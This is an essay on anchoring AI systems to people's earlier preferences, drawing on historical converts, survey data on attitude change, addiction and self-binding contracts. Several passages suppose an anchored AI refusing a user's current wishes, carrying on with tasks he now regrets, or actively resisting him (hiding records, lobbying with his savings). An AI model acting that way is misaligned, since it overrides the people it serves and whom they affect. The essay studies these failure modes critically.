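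This defence works best where a change relieves identifiable people of an obvious harm. It applies fairly well to same-sex marriage, although opponents expected damage to an institution that others relied on. It applies much less well to changing ideas about honour or about what people owe their cousins, which may be better described as drift than as progress.

### Whether only beliefs about means changed

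Some people who think about AI alignment reject premise 2. They think a person's fundamental values stay fixed, and that apparent changes in them are changes in beliefs about facts or about the best means to an end. If so, an AI anchored to those values could update its beliefs and reach the new position at the same time as the person, or sooner.

Franklin's visit to the school fits this account well. He held a false belief about what Black children could learn and corrected it after watching them learn. David Blankenhorn, a well-known opponent of same-sex marriage who had testified against it in court, also fits. When he came to accept it, he told Connecticut Public (2012) that nothing had changed in what he had said at the trial or written in his book. He said the reasons for accepting same-sex marriage now outweighed the reasons for fighting it, and he asked what evidence there was that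 10 or 15 years of fighting had helped. Portman also presented his new position as a consequence of the faith and conservatism he had always had, though a politician explaining a reversal has an incentive to stress continuity.

Newton is harder to classify. He wrote that he would probably have left the trade sooner had he considered it "unlawful and wrong", which suggests that he had wanted to do right all along. But he didn't need any new fact about the trade to condemn it. The pamphlet describes floggings, thumbscrews, and captives lying side by side like books on a shelf, all of which he had witnessed by 1754. He later came to believe that the trade was wrong, which is a moral belief.

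If moral beliefs count as beliefs about means, then anyone who has always wanted to do the right thing has kept the same fundamental value. This makes the claim hard to refute, but it gives an AI very little guidance. The value is ambiguous in the same way as a man's request that his assistant book his wife's favourite restaurant, which could mean the one he has in mind or whichever one she likes best. If the anchor records that Newton wanted to do whatever was right, the AI must settle moral questions for itself and may reach answers that he would hate at any age. If it records that he regarded slave trading as an honest calling, the AI will support the trade. His logbooks would have provided plenty of evidence for the second reading to a design such as PreDCA, which infers a person's goals from his behaviour.

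The claim also fails for slaveholders who valued slavery for its own sake because it ranked them above other people. No discovery about Black children's memories would have changed that preference.

Newton's account of his friends shows a further weakness in Premise 2. He never considered the case against the trade in 1750, so he never rejected it. If a friend had raised it, he might have dismissed it or been shaken by it. A fixed anchor treats a question the person had never thought about as one he had settled.

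### Refusing, carrying on and resisting

An AI could work against a person's change of mind by refusing to help them act on it. An AI anchored to John Newton's earlier preferences would have refused to draft his pamphlet against the slave trade, but he would have written it himself.

An AI anchored to earlier preferences could also carry on with what it was already doing. Newton's AI would have left his money in slave ships, and Franklin's would have kept placing advertisements for slaves, both following instructions the men now regretted. An AI could do this without opposing the person's change of mind. Carrying on may do more harm than a refusal, because it continues the practice the person now condemns.

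Or the AI could resist by turning Gronniosaw away, losing the journal that records 62 deaths, or spending Newton's savings on lobbying against Wilberforce.

Carroll and colleagues' formal model of a fixed anchor easily leads to resistance, as with the cooking robot and the onion pot. But a designer could instead use the anchor to limit the AI's own actions. The AI would decline anything the person's earlier self had ruled out, drop any task she cancelled, and leave her free to act by other means. Premise 3 is true of such an AI only in the weak sense that it won't help.

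How much an agent's refusal matters depends on what other means the person has. Newton needed only paper and a printer. A person whose agent has sole control of her accounts might find that a refusal stops her altogether. She could ask to replace the agent, but if that is easy, someone manipulating her could persuade her to do it. An anchor that is harder to escape protects her better from manipulation but also obstructs her growth more.

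In Newton's and Franklin's cases, other people would also have suffered most of the harm. Dale and Saad suggest that there may be nothing wrong with aligning an assistant to a person's preferences if the assistant can significantly affect only that person. But a slave trader's preferences are mostly about what happens to others, who never agreed to have an assistant anchored to them. A separate rule against harming third parties would have helped only if the people who wrote it counted captives as third parties, and an engineer in Liverpool in 1750 might well not have counted them.

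### Other routes to the same improvement

A single anchored AI would probably not have saved the slave trade. Newton doubted that his pamphlet was necessary, since many able writers had already taken up the subject. Juhnke regards men such as Anthony Benezet and Granville Sharp as the driving force of the antislavery movement, which Franklin joined late. Portman observed that roughly twice as many Americans supported same-sex marriage in 2013 as when he voted against it. Still, the abolition committee evidently valued a former captain's testimony, and few captains were offering any.

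People also hold themselves back without an AI. In 1787, according to Liberty Fund, members of Franklin's society urged him to speak against slavery at the Constitutional Convention. He declined, fearing that the issue would weaken support for the new Constitution.

Premise 4 is more plausible if nearly everyone has an anchored AI, and in that case much depends on who drives moral change. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that people who benefit from an injustice reason about it with a bias, and that correcting this bias requires mass resistance by the victims. If she is right, anchors would not prevent the first push for change, because it comes from people who opposed the injustice from the beginning. An enslaved man's AI, anchored to his wish to be free, would keep working for his freedom. But slaveholders would have had more money and more capable AIs, which would all have helped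 them resist change.

A critical commentary on Anderson's *Moral bias and corrective practices* objects that she draws a general law from one country's history, although slavery ended rather differently in England and its empire. It adds that animals and people not yet born cannot organise mass resistance. Any improvement in their treatment has to begin with others changing their minds, or with new people who never held the old view, so universal anchoring would hold back progress most for these groups.

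### People who changed for the worse

The same argument can also support anchoring, because some changes of view made people worse. Their earlier selves would have been appalled, and an AI anchored to those earlier selves would have worked against the change.

Newton wrote that he knew of no way of making money, even highway robbery, that did more to destroy a person's moral sense than his own trade. He had often heard one captain boast of devising agonising deaths for captives who had rebelled. He also repeated a report, which he could not confirm, that a ship's mate threw a crying infant into the sea because it disturbed his sleep. He wrote that such men had once been as humane as anyone else.

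Suppose one of them had anchored his AI on the day he first signed on. If the thought of torturing anyone would have horrified him that day, the AI would have refused to help him do it later, which would have protected him from becoming crueler. But it would also have kept helping with the voyage, which he had agreed to, and would have opposed him if he had later become an abolitionist.

Franklin's writings show how easily anchoring could lead to either outcome. In January 1770, a year after he revised his essay, he published a dialogue defending the American colonies against Sharp's charge that slaveholders did not deserve liberty. He described most slaves as vengeful and extremely cruel, and used this to excuse harsh laws. Juhnke and Liberty Fund both stress that he was writing for a political purpose, so he may not have changed his mind. An AI anchored to the 1769 essay would have refused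 to draft that passage. If it had instead taken the 1770 dialogue at face value, it would have held him to those views even after he became president of the abolition society.

Ordinary Germans under the Nazis are a more familiar case. After the war, the American journalist Milton Mayer got to know ten former Nazi party members in a small German town and wrote about them in *They Thought They Were Free* (1955). An academic he met there said that each of the regime's steps had been only slightly worse than the last, so people kept waiting for one bad enough to justify objecting.

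A fixed anchor is well suited to catching gradual change of this kind, because it always compares the present with the same date. An AI anchored to 1930 would have compared each new request with what the man wanted in 1930, not with what he had accepted the month before. If he would have been ashamed to denounce a neighbour in 1930, it would have refused to help him do so in 1938. But it would have done nothing about hatreds he already held in 1930. And an AI anchored to a man's Nazi ideas in 1938 would have kept acting on them after 1945, whatever he had learned by then.

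*Evolution and the Possibility of Moral Progress* describes one way leaders bring about such changes. People tend to care less about outsiders when resources are scarce and groups are in violent conflict, conditions like those in which humans evolved. A leader can get much the same effect in a safe and prosperous country by persuading people that they are under threat, often by blaming their problems on outsiders portrayed as dangerous. A recruiter for a violent movement can use the same method on one lonely person. If the recruit had anchored his AI to his preferences a year earlier, it would not buy weapons for him or send his savings to the movement, however sincerely he asked.

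Premise 4 is as uncertain here as it was for moral growth. A regime that can no longer rely on people's agents may threaten the people directly, and a movement may give recruits its own agents.

### How hindsight selects the cases

Past cases of moral progress and moral decline together show that a fixed anchor preserves good and bad values alike. This refutes the claim that anchoring is safe because it changes nothing, but it doesn't show that people should do without anchors. That would require knowing how often people's values change for the better, how often for the worse, and how much is at stake each time. Famous examples can't provide those rates, because people chose the examples by how they turned out.

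Newton appears in discussions of moral progress because he came to share the view of slavery that most people now hold. If the slave trade had survived and stayed respectable, historians might remember him, if at all, as a captain who lost his nerve. People who moved away from today's values usually come up in discussions of other topics, such as radicalisation or corruption, so they seldom come to mind when someone asks which changes an anchor would have blocked. *Most Progress Not In Morals*, another of Hanson's essays, opens with Herodotus's remark that everyone thinks the customs he grew up with are the best.

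The essay *Narrowing Circle* points out that random data can look like a trend, especially if somebody leaves out a few points. It gives the example of a drunk who starts beside a wall and staggers at random. He will tend to end up further from the wall, although he never aimed a step in that direction. To tell whether moral concern has widened, one would also have to look for cases where it narrowed, and these are less well recorded. Converts to a winning cause publish pamphlets, but it was John Newton, not the sailors themselves, who described how the slave trade had brutalised them.

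Converts also revise their own histories. In 1789 Franklin told the Quaker abolitionist John Wright that he had helped to sow the first seeds of the antislavery cause by printing those two books about sixty years earlier. As Juhnke points out, he was dealing in slaves when he printed them. If Franklin had described his youthful values to an AI in 1789, it would have recorded the preferences of an early abolitionist, whereas an AI he had used in 1731 would have had a record of his advertisements for slaves.

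## Whether moral change comes from changed minds or new generations

John Newton and Rob Portman changed their minds, but a society's average view can shift even if no individual's view does. Older people die, and younger people who never shared their views take their place. Sociologists call this cohort replacement. A cohort is everyone born in the same year or group of years.

Suppose each person's AI keeps to the views she held as a young adult and stops running when she dies. Such anchors would block a great deal of moral change if societies change mainly because individuals change their minds, but little if they change mainly through new generations replacing old ones, because each generation's AIs would be anchored to its own views. Surveys that have repeated the same questions for decades provide some evidence about which process contributes more, though examples of famous converts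 can't settle the matter.

### Splitting a trend in two

A hypothetical town always has two equally large groups of adults, born 20 years apart. The table gives the share of each group that approves of some practice.

| Year of birth | Approval in 2000 | Approval in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 20% | (no longer alive) |
| 1970 | 40% | 50% |
| 1990 | (not yet adult) | 70% |
| Whole town | 30% | 60% |

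Approval in the town rose by 30 points. To split such a rise, Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, use a method from the sociologist Glenn Firebaugh. It predicts approval from the year of the survey and the person's year of birth:

approval = a + b × survey year + c × birth year

People born in 1970 became 10 points more approving over 20 years, so b is 0.5 points a year. In either survey, approval is 20 points higher in the younger group than in the group born 20 years earlier, so c is 1 point per birth year. Between the surveys, 20 years passed and the average birth year rose by 20, from 1960 to 1980. Change within cohorts therefore accounts for 0.5 × 20 = 10 points of the rise, and replacement for 1 × 20 = 20 points.

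The method can't separate the effects of ageing from the other two. If people become less accepting as they grow older, for instance, this affects both parts of the estimate. Change within a cohort is also a net figure, so it misses individual changes in opposite directions that cancel out.

If everyone in this town anchors an AI in 2000 or on reaching adulthood, then in 2020 the AIs of people born in 1970 still reflect 40% approval, and those of people born in 1990 reflect 70%. The AIs average 55%, five points behind their users, which is a smaller gap than the 10 points of change within cohorts. The gap is small because the younger group had already absorbed the newer outlook before it chose its anchors. This assumes that the older group's AIs don't influence what young people come to believe, which is optimistic if many of those AIs also talk to the young.

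### Same-sex marriage and interracial marriage

Rosenfeld's *Moving a Mountain* reports that in 1988, 11.6% of Americans thought same-sex couples should have the right to marry, and by 2016, 59.2% did. The replacement of older generations by younger ones is too slow to produce most of a change that fast. In work published in 2011 and 2012, the sociologist Dawn Michelle Baunach attributed only about a third of the shift to it. *Increased Support for Same-sex Marriage in the US*, a 2020 study of 13,483 adults surveyed in 1988 and between 2004 and 2018, also found that support rose mainly because people of all ages became more favorable.

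Pew Research Center polls show the same change within generations. The Society Pages' *same sex different attitudes* reports that support for same-sex marriage rose from 17% in 2003 to 31% in 2013 among people born between 1928 and 1945, and from 51% to 70% among those born after 1980. When Pew asked people why they had changed their minds, about a third said they knew someone who was gay, as Portman did.

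Kranjac and Wagmiller used the General Social Survey, which has covered American adults since 1972. They studied a different question, whether sexual relations between two adults of the same sex are wrong, because it has been in the survey for longer. The share answering "not wrong at all" rose from 11.8% in 1973 to 58.3% in 2018. Change within cohorts accounted for 27.2 points of the rise and cohort replacement for 17.4. The straight-line method doesn't assign the small remainder to either.

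The balance shifted over time, which a single figure for the whole period doesn't show. Between 1973 and 1991, replacement added 4.8 points, but existing cohorts became less accepting and cancelled almost all of this. From 2002 to 2018, replacement added 8.2 points and change within cohorts added 21.0, or 78.9% of the total.

Views on interracial marriage changed very differently. More than 40% of American adults supported a law against it in 1972, and three decades later so few did that the General Social Survey dropped the question. In *Cohorts and Cultural Change* (2023), the sociologist Stephen Vaisey estimates that about 85% of the change came from younger generations replacing older ones.

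Hout (2022), in *America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends*, compared 283 questions from the same survey, including some about behavior. He measured how much answers varied between cohorts after controlling for survey year, and between survey years after controlling for cohort. Cohorts differed more than years on 69% of the questions. For gay marriage, the two measures were equal, at 0.23. For whether white people have a right to exclude Black people, they were 0.24 between cohorts and 0.16 between years, and they were almost the same for objections to a close relative marrying a Black person.

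Hout's figures describe how answers vary, while Vaisey's 85% is a share of a trend, but both suggest that replacement mattered more for race than for gay marriage. Immigration also added new people. The trends in racial attitudes were weaker after Hout adjusted for demographic changes, which he takes as a sign that growing Hispanic and Asian populations reduced prejudice. Opinion on abortion barely changed, whether through replacement or through people changing their minds, and ranked 237th of the 283 questions for overall change.

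### How often people change their minds for good

Panel surveys question the same people each time, so unlike surveys that question different people each time, they can show whether a particular person changed. But a person who gives a new answer may have misread the question, or may go back to her old view by the following year.

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, found a way to tell lasting changes from temporary ones. They used 183 items from General Social Survey panels that interviewed people three times, about two years apart, between 2006 and 2014. Their model predicts the third answer from the earlier two:

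predicted third answer = α + φβ × second answer + (1 − φ)β × first answer

Here α is a constant, β reflects how predictable the third answer is overall, and φ is the weight on the more recent answer. If people have settled views and only waver around them, the first and second answers predict the third equally well, and φ is 0.5. If people change and stay changed, the second answer predicts the third better, and φ rises towards 1.

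For example, the survey asked whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all of them had only been wavering, about half, or 129, would have repeated the new answer at the third interview, but 147 did. Those 18 extra people are less than 1% of the sample, yet this question showed more lasting change than three quarters of the others.

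About 40% of the items showed no lasting change. On most items, fewer than 1% of people permanently changed their views, and the share never exceeded 5%. Gay rights were again an exception, as all six items on the subject showed lasting change.

These rates are larger than they look, because each covers only two years and one question. If 0.5% of people permanently changed their answer to each of the 183 items every two years, the average person would change about one answer in that time. An AI anchored to a woman's views at 30 would then be out of date on about seven items by the time she was 45, though few of those would be moral questions.

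The model also misses one kind of change that matters for moral progress. If everyone moves in the same direction by the same amount, the shift changes the constant α but not φ. Kiley and Vaisey found only weak signs of lasting change on marijuana and inferred that generational replacement drove the trend towards legalization. This limitation makes their inference doubtful. Hout's figures for the same question, over a much longer period, are 0.19 between years and 0.18 between cohorts, so existing adults seem to have changed their views too.

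Later work has mostly supported the finding that lasting change is rare. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, analyzed each panel separately with a different statistical method. Of 536 tests, 71% favored settled views, 16% favored lasting change, and the rest were inconclusive. Vaisey and Kiley caution that settled views can still change when circumstances do, although this seems to happen mostly around major public events.

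Lersch made the main challenge in *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), using panels that ran for up to 36 years. He argued that people keep adapting as they enter new situations. For 297 of his 428 items, the best-fitting model was one in which each person drifts steadily in their own direction. But the drift was slow, averaging about 0.07 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers differ) over ten years, according to Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*.

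Edelmann and colleagues argue that the two sides' results were fairly close, and that they disagreed because both had focused on whether people change rather than how much. They combined both sets of data, 609 items from five countries, and set aside random wavering. Change within people during the study accounted for a median of 9.4% of the remaining variation, and differences that already existed between people accounted for the rest. Views on gender roles and civil liberties changed especially little, while life satisfaction and confidence in particular leaders changed more. *Incremental Predictive Gain from Change*, a paper for an August 2026 conference, reports a similar result from British data. On several questions, allowing for lasting change improved predictions of people's answers only a little.

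These findings describe averages. In *The Promises and Pitfalls of Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Keskintürk (2024) used simulations to test what such surveys can show about who changed and by how much, and they urge caution in making claims about individuals. The surveys also record opinions on particular practices, so they can't show whether a person's deeper values changed along with her answer.

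### What anchors would have blocked

Anchoring AIs to their users' earlier preferences would have blocked little of the change in attitudes toward interracial marriage, provided each anchor ended when its user died. Most people who opposed interracial marriage in 1972 never changed their minds, so their AIs would have kept doing roughly what those people wanted. Their grandchildren's AIs would have started from a different view. The same probably holds for gender roles and civil liberties, where adults' opinions are especially stable.

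Attitudes toward same-sex relationships are the clearest counterexample. Existing cohorts became 21 points more accepting between 2002 and 2018, and AIs anchored in 2002 would have missed most of that change. Generational replacement was adding about half a point a year, so it would have needed another four decades to produce the same change. Even where replacement eventually brings the same result, a couple who want to marry may not live to see it.

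Nobody surveyed opinion on the slave trade in Newton's time, so there is no way to tell how much of that change came from people changing their minds and how much from new generations. The surveys also come mostly from a few rich countries in the past half-century. A period of fiercer moral conflict might look more like the gay rights case than the typical one.

The anchor date matters as well, since an anchor set at 18 would block more change than one set at 30. Kiley and Vaisey found that younger and older people changed by different amounts on 22 items, and the young changed more on 14 of them. For some items, including whether doctors should let terminally ill patients die, all signs of lasting change disappeared after age 30. Rawlings, Johnston and Eagle (2025), in *Peer Networks and Ideological Consistency*, followed two cohorts of divinity students to explain why students often become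 more liberal, and stress the influence of fellow students. Education makes a smaller difference. Edelmann and colleagues found that on more than 80% of the General Social Survey items, personal change accounted for more of the variation among people without a college degree than among those with one, but usually by less than two percentage points.

### When the dead keep their AIs

Generational replacement changes a society because people who die stop voting, spending, hiring and arguing. But a man could leave his money under the control of an AI agent with instructions to keep promoting his causes, and it could do so for centuries. Even an AI that had followed his current wishes all his life would then be anchored to his last wishes, because he could no longer change his mind.

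Suppose that in the imaginary town, the AIs of people born in 1950 keep running after their users die, with as much influence as anyone else's. In 2020 the three groups of anchored AIs reflect approval rates of 20%, 40% and 70%, an average of 43%, while 60% of living people approve. If the AIs of living people followed their users' current views, the average would rise only to 47%. Most of the gap comes from the AIs of the dead, and it could widen if the dead users' investments grow faster than their heirs' incomes.

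Very long lives would have a similar effect even without anchors. If the town's oldest group had survived to 2020 and become 10 points more approving, as the next group did, approval would have reached 50% instead of 60%. At the pace Lersch found, a person who kept drifting in one direction for a century would move by about 0.7 standard deviations. Nobody knows whether people who expected to live for centuries would become less open to changing their views or stay as open as the young.

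Institutions can outlive their founders, but their trustees are replaced over time, and new trustees tend to interpret an old charter by the standards of their own day. Suppose a scholarship fund's 1925 charter restricts awards to white applicants. Later human trustees might ignore the clause or ask a court to remove it. An AI anchored to the founder's intentions would keep rejecting other applicants, more consistently than any human trustee would.

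In *The Abolition of Man*, C. S. Lewis feared that one generation could gain the power to fix the values of all later ones, who would live under "the dead hand of the great planners and conditioners". In an essay on the book, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes the worry seriously, though he rejects parts of Lewis's argument. He points out that if a single generation decided the future's values, even fairly and democratically, the people deciding would be very few compared with the people affected. Unlike Lewis's planners, AIs acting for the dead would leave later people free to form their own values, but those people would have less money and influence to act on them.

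Keeping older views in circulation may benefit a society. Vaisey suggests that older cohorts may steady it, much as statisticians restrain a model so that it doesn't fit its latest data too closely. Until now, each cohort's influence has faded as its members died. If AIs kept acting on people's preferences after they died, the influence of past generations would accumulate.

Christiano notes that handing over to the next generation may become optional. He is relatively calm about ordinary drift between generations, partly because he hopes later generations will be more right than his own.

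One objection is that this reassurance depends on each generation handing over control to the next, as before. If later generations have tended to be more right, one reason may be that their elders could neither choose successors who agreed with them nor refuse to be succeeded. People who could do either might leave control only to heirs who shared their views, or to an AI that always would. They could also have an AI raise those heirs to agree with them, which is far from the open deliberation that Christiano trusts.

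He could reply that people who share his intuition would hand over what they have anyway, since they expect their successors to be wiser. But those most certain of their own views would be the least willing to do this. As the others died and passed on what they had, the people who never did so would keep their share, and their AIs could keep increasing it.

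## Prejudice, addiction and ignorance in the earlier self

The harm an anchored AI does, during its user's life or afterwards, depends partly on what was wrong with the user's preferences at the anchor date. Critics tend to mention prejudice, addiction and ignorance together, but a remedy for one may not help with the others. Better information can correct an ignorant person's plans without changing her aims. An addict usually knows the facts and often wishes he wanted something else, so the AI can take guidance from that wish. A bigot may know the facts and be content with what he wants, so neither remedy may help.

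### Mistakes about means

Suppose a man wants to raise incomes in a poor region. On the anchor date, he tells his AI to spend part of his salary every year on shipping used clothes there. He values the result at +10 if the clothes help and at −10 if they put local tailors out of work, and he thinks they have an 80% chance of helping. The expected value of shipping them is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, which is higher than the 0 he assigns to doing nothing.

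Years later, new research lowers the chance to 30%, and the expected value falls to 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10 = −4. An AI anchored to his instruction keeps shipping clothes. An AI anchored only to the values he gave the outcomes updates the probabilities itself and stops, which serves those same values better.

Anchoring an AI to informed preferences of this kind answers much of the objection from ignorance, including in cases like Franklin's. But the AI has to know which of a person's wishes are ends and which are means, and people seldom say. The man, for example, may also have liked the thought of a stranger wearing his old coat. An AI that revises its beliefs is also open to a new kind of attack. Someone who can't change what a woman wanted at 30 can still try to convince her AI that giving him the money is the best way to achieve it.

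### Experiences that change what a person values

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses experiences that teach a person something she could not have learned in any other way and also change what she cares about. Her best-known example is becoming a parent. She also imagines becoming a vampire. Everyone who has done it recommends it, but the change may have altered what they value.

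In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) describes his difficulty deciding whether to become a parent. He had wondered for more than a decade whether to adopt. He disliked the idea of having less time for his friends, but he had watched some of them come to value time with a new child more than time with him.

A man in this position might anchor his AI and then adopt a daughter. The AI may have known every relevant fact beforehand, including that he would probably come to prefer her company to his friends'. But that is a forecast of his later preferences, which the anchored AI must disregard, so it will keep putting his evenings out with friends ahead of time with his daughter.

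One could reply that he was ignorant after all, because he didn't know what it is like to love a particular child. Paul would agree, but she thinks no description could have told him. To work out what he would have wanted had he known, the AI would have to imagine him after the experience, when he already has the new values. What he would have wanted then becomes hard to separate from what he wants now.

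But his later contentment doesn't prove that the new values are better. Pettigrew gives the example of Deborah, who has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around 40, but if she waits three months there is no such risk. She will love whichever child she has and be glad she didn't have a different one, but she should still wait. Pettigrew concludes that "I'll be glad I did it" is a bad argument in general, partly because it ignores what the person wants at the time of the choice. An AI would therefore need a better reason to abandon a person's earlier preferences than a prediction that she will be happy with how she has changed.

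### When the anchor date falls during an addiction

Suppose a man's AI does his shopping, and he starts to drink heavily at 35. If the AI is anchored to his preferences at 30, when he hardly drank, it won't order spirits for him on a bad night, even if he pleads. If it is anchored to his preferences at 40, it will order them regularly and continue after he stops drinking at 42, just as the AI in Carroll and colleagues' example kept supplying Bob with conspiracy theories.

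An anchor set during an addiction need not work this way if it records more than what the person buys. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out in his 1971 paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* that people have desires about their own desires. An unwilling addict craves a drug but wants not to act on the craving. A willing addict craves it and is happy to act on the craving. Frankfurt used the word "wanton" for someone who doesn't care which of his desires he acts on.

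The table shows what an anchored AI would do for each kind of addict, assuming the man wanted nothing to do with the drug before he became addicted.

| What the anchor records | Set before the addiction | Set during it, unwilling addict | Set during it, willing addict |
|---|---|---|---|
| What he seeks out | Refuses the drug | Supplies the drug | Supplies the drug |
| What he wants to want | Refuses the drug | Refuses the drug | Supplies the drug |

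Recording what a person wants to want helps outside addiction too. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness and regards joking as a waste of time, but wishes he valued seriousness a little less. He thinks spending time with his friend Gail would change him in that way. An AI anchored to his ordinary preferences might decline Gail's invitations. One anchored to his wishes about those preferences would accept them, which would leave room for the growth he already hopes for, though not for any he hasn't thought of.

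All this assumes that the craving and the wish to be rid of it have different standing. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) shows why that needs an argument. Someone plans to watch one episode of a television series during her coffee break. After the first episode she prefers to watch another, and after the second she wishes she had stopped at one. If we judge her choices only by her preferences at the time, we can't say that her plan was right and watching the second episode was wrong, because each matched what she preferred at that moment. The paper ends by suggesting that philosophers drop this standard and accept that a passing preference can misrepresent what a person really values.

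Pettigrew similarly thinks that a man who reaches for another chocolate still cares more about his health but is acting on an urge. He applies this to Bill, a lifelong atheist who panics on his deathbed and asks for a priest. In Pettigrew's view, Bill still has an atheist's values, so he shouldn't send for one. Brenda, also an atheist, finds God while looking at Michelangelo's *Pietà*. A car accident on the way home leaves her dying, and she too asks for a priest. Pettigrew thinks her values have really changed, so she may send for one. An AI anchored to their earlier preferences would refuse both requests. If Pettigrew is right about Bill, refusing him would serve his present values, but the AI would need to be very sure of that before denying a frightened, dying man a priest.

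### What happens when people bind themselves

Economists have tested weaker forms of anchoring, in which a person who wants to quit something agrees in advance to lose money if they relapse. *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) reports the best-known trial, which involved 2,000 smokers on the Philippine island of Mindanao. A local bank offered some of them a contract called CARES. Those who signed deposited money for six months, usually through a collector who visited every week, and then took a urine test. The bank returned the money without interest if they passed and gave it to charity if they failed.

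Nearly three quarters of the smokers who received the offer said they wanted to stop at some time in their lives, but only 83 of the 781 (11%) signed. Those who signed put in an average of 553 pesos (about $11), roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes over the six months. About two thirds of them failed to quit.

The bank gave everyone a surprise test after a year, when no money depended on the result. Roughly 9% to 15% of the control group passed, and smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass. The ranges reflect different assumptions about people who didn't take the test.

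The contracts themselves probably don't explain the whole difference. In the largest wave of the trial, 11.5% of the 515 smokers offered a contract passed the surprise test, against 8.5% of the control group, counting everyone who missed the test as a smoker. But only nine of the 49 people who signed in that wave passed, which is 1.7% of the 515. Even if none of the nine would have quit otherwise, more than one percentage point of the gap must have come from chance or from people who didn't sign. Giné and colleagues suggest that just hearing about the contract may have encouraged some smokers. J-PAL's *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines* adds that nobody knows how much the collectors' visits contributed.

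Later trials also found that few people will stake their own money, though those who do may benefit considerably. *Randomized Trial of Four Financial-Incentive Programs for Smoking Cessation* (Halpern, French and colleagues, 2015) enrolled 2,538 employees of an American pharmacy company and their friends and relatives. Of those offered about $800 for quitting, 90% accepted, but only 13.7% accepted when $150 of it had to be their own deposit. More people therefore quit for six months in the reward programs (15.7%) than in the deposit programs (10.2%). But among people who would have accepted either, the researchers estimated that deposits raised the quit rate by 13 percentage points more than rewards did, with a confidence interval of 3 to 23 points.

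Whether people agree to bind themselves may depend a good deal on when they are asked. Anderson, Horn and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Combined Financial Incentives and Deposit Contract Intervention for Smoking Cessation*, asked 59 low-income smokers in Connecticut whether they would stake rewards they had not yet earned, and 26 agreed. In another group, they waited two months and asked those who had quit and earned the money. Only six people qualified, and none agreed. The trial was too small to show whether the contracts helped anyone quit, but it fits the idea that people bind themselves more readily before they face temptation.

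Some people will give up money to restrict their own behavior. Schilbach (2019), in *Alcohol and Self-Control*, studied 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers in Chennai, India, who drank heavily. He let some of them choose between a fixed daily payment and one that was higher if they arrived at the study office sober. More than a third chose the payment tied to sobriety even when the fixed payment was larger than the most they could earn by arriving sober. The incentives raised the share who arrived sober by 13 percentage points, and the men saved about 50% more. But the incentives only required sobriety at the study office, and the men still drank almost as much as before, later in the day.

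A signature on a commitment contract is not always good evidence of a considered wish. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues offered people contracts that rewarded them for going to the gym more often and contracts that rewarded them for going less often. About half of those who took a contract to go more also took one to go less. John argues in *When Commitment Fails* that commitment contracts can harm people who only partly foresee their problems with self-control. Such a person might accept a penalty that is too small to stop him, then relapse and pay it.

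All these contracts let people give in if they accept a penalty. A fixed anchor would not, and in that respect it is more like self-exclusion, in which gamblers ask casinos or betting sites to turn them away. Gamblers usually sign up while they are addicted, so they record their resolve to stop, as Frankfurt's unwilling addict would want. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour*, a review, describes one study in which symptoms eased after six months of exclusion and another in which about a third of participants broke the ban. Swedish gamblers often get around their national ban by using unlicensed sites abroad, according to *Exploring the Users' Perspective of the Nationwide Self-Exclusion Service for Gambling Disorder*. An AI that controlled a gambler's accounts could prevent this by refusing to send money to those sites.

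*The Efficacy of Voluntary Self-Exclusions in Reducing Gambling* reports that most British online casino players gambled again after a short exclusion, but only a minority did after a long one. More determined people may choose longer bans, so the length itself may not explain the difference. Gamblers disagree about how long a ban should last. In *'We are not the ones to blame'*, a German interview study, a man called Carl says that a ban has to be lifelong, but also that it should perhaps be reversible at some point.

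### Prejudice that a person endorses

Some prejudice rests on false beliefs, and some is unwelcome to the person who has it. A man who thinks his new neighbours are thieves may change his mind when he sees the crime figures. Another man notices that he distrusts people with a certain accent and hates this about himself. He resembles the unwilling addict, and an AI that followed what he wants to want would not help him avoid those people.

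A person can accept every statistic about his neighbours' honesty and still not want them next door, because he thinks people like him should rank above people like them. He may also approve of this attitude. If he occasionally feels sympathy for them, he sees it as a weakness, much as an unwilling addict sees a craving. An AI that followed what he wants to want would help him suppress that sympathy.

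In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery but feels guilty, because a slaveholding society has taught him that this is theft. He writes a letter telling Jim's owner where to find him, and feels clean for the first time in his life. Then he remembers Jim's kindness and tears the letter up, expecting to go to hell for it. An AI anchored to the preferences Huck wished he had would have sent the letter. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett used the story in 1974 to show that sympathy can be a better guide than moral principles.

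Prejudice can also turn a person against himself. A gay man who grew up among people who despised homosexuality may wish at 18 that he weren't attracted to men. By Frankfurt's test he looks like an unwilling addict, but his desire is harmless and he is mistaken in wanting to be rid of it. If he anchored his AI to that wish, it might still be looking for ways to change him at 40, when he is happily married to a man.

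If the person endorsed a prejudice on the anchor date, the AI therefore has no better preference from that date to appeal to. Somebody has to correct the prejudice with an outside standard, such as a rule that the AI won't act on certain preferences, whoever holds them. The people who write the rule may share the prejudice, as with the slave trade.

### The nobleman and the bigot

So far the later self has usually been the wiser one. Derek Parfit's best-known example of self-binding, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), is designed to favor the earlier self. A young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates and means to give them to the peasants. He knows his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to revoke it, as he does in middle age,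 and to regard the man who asks "only as his corrupted later self".

Parfit thinks that the young man's wife may reasonably feel unable to release herself from her promise to him. Only he could release her, but in an important sense he no longer exists. For Parfit, what matters in such cases is how strongly memories, beliefs, aims and character connect one self to another, and these connections can weaken over a lifetime.

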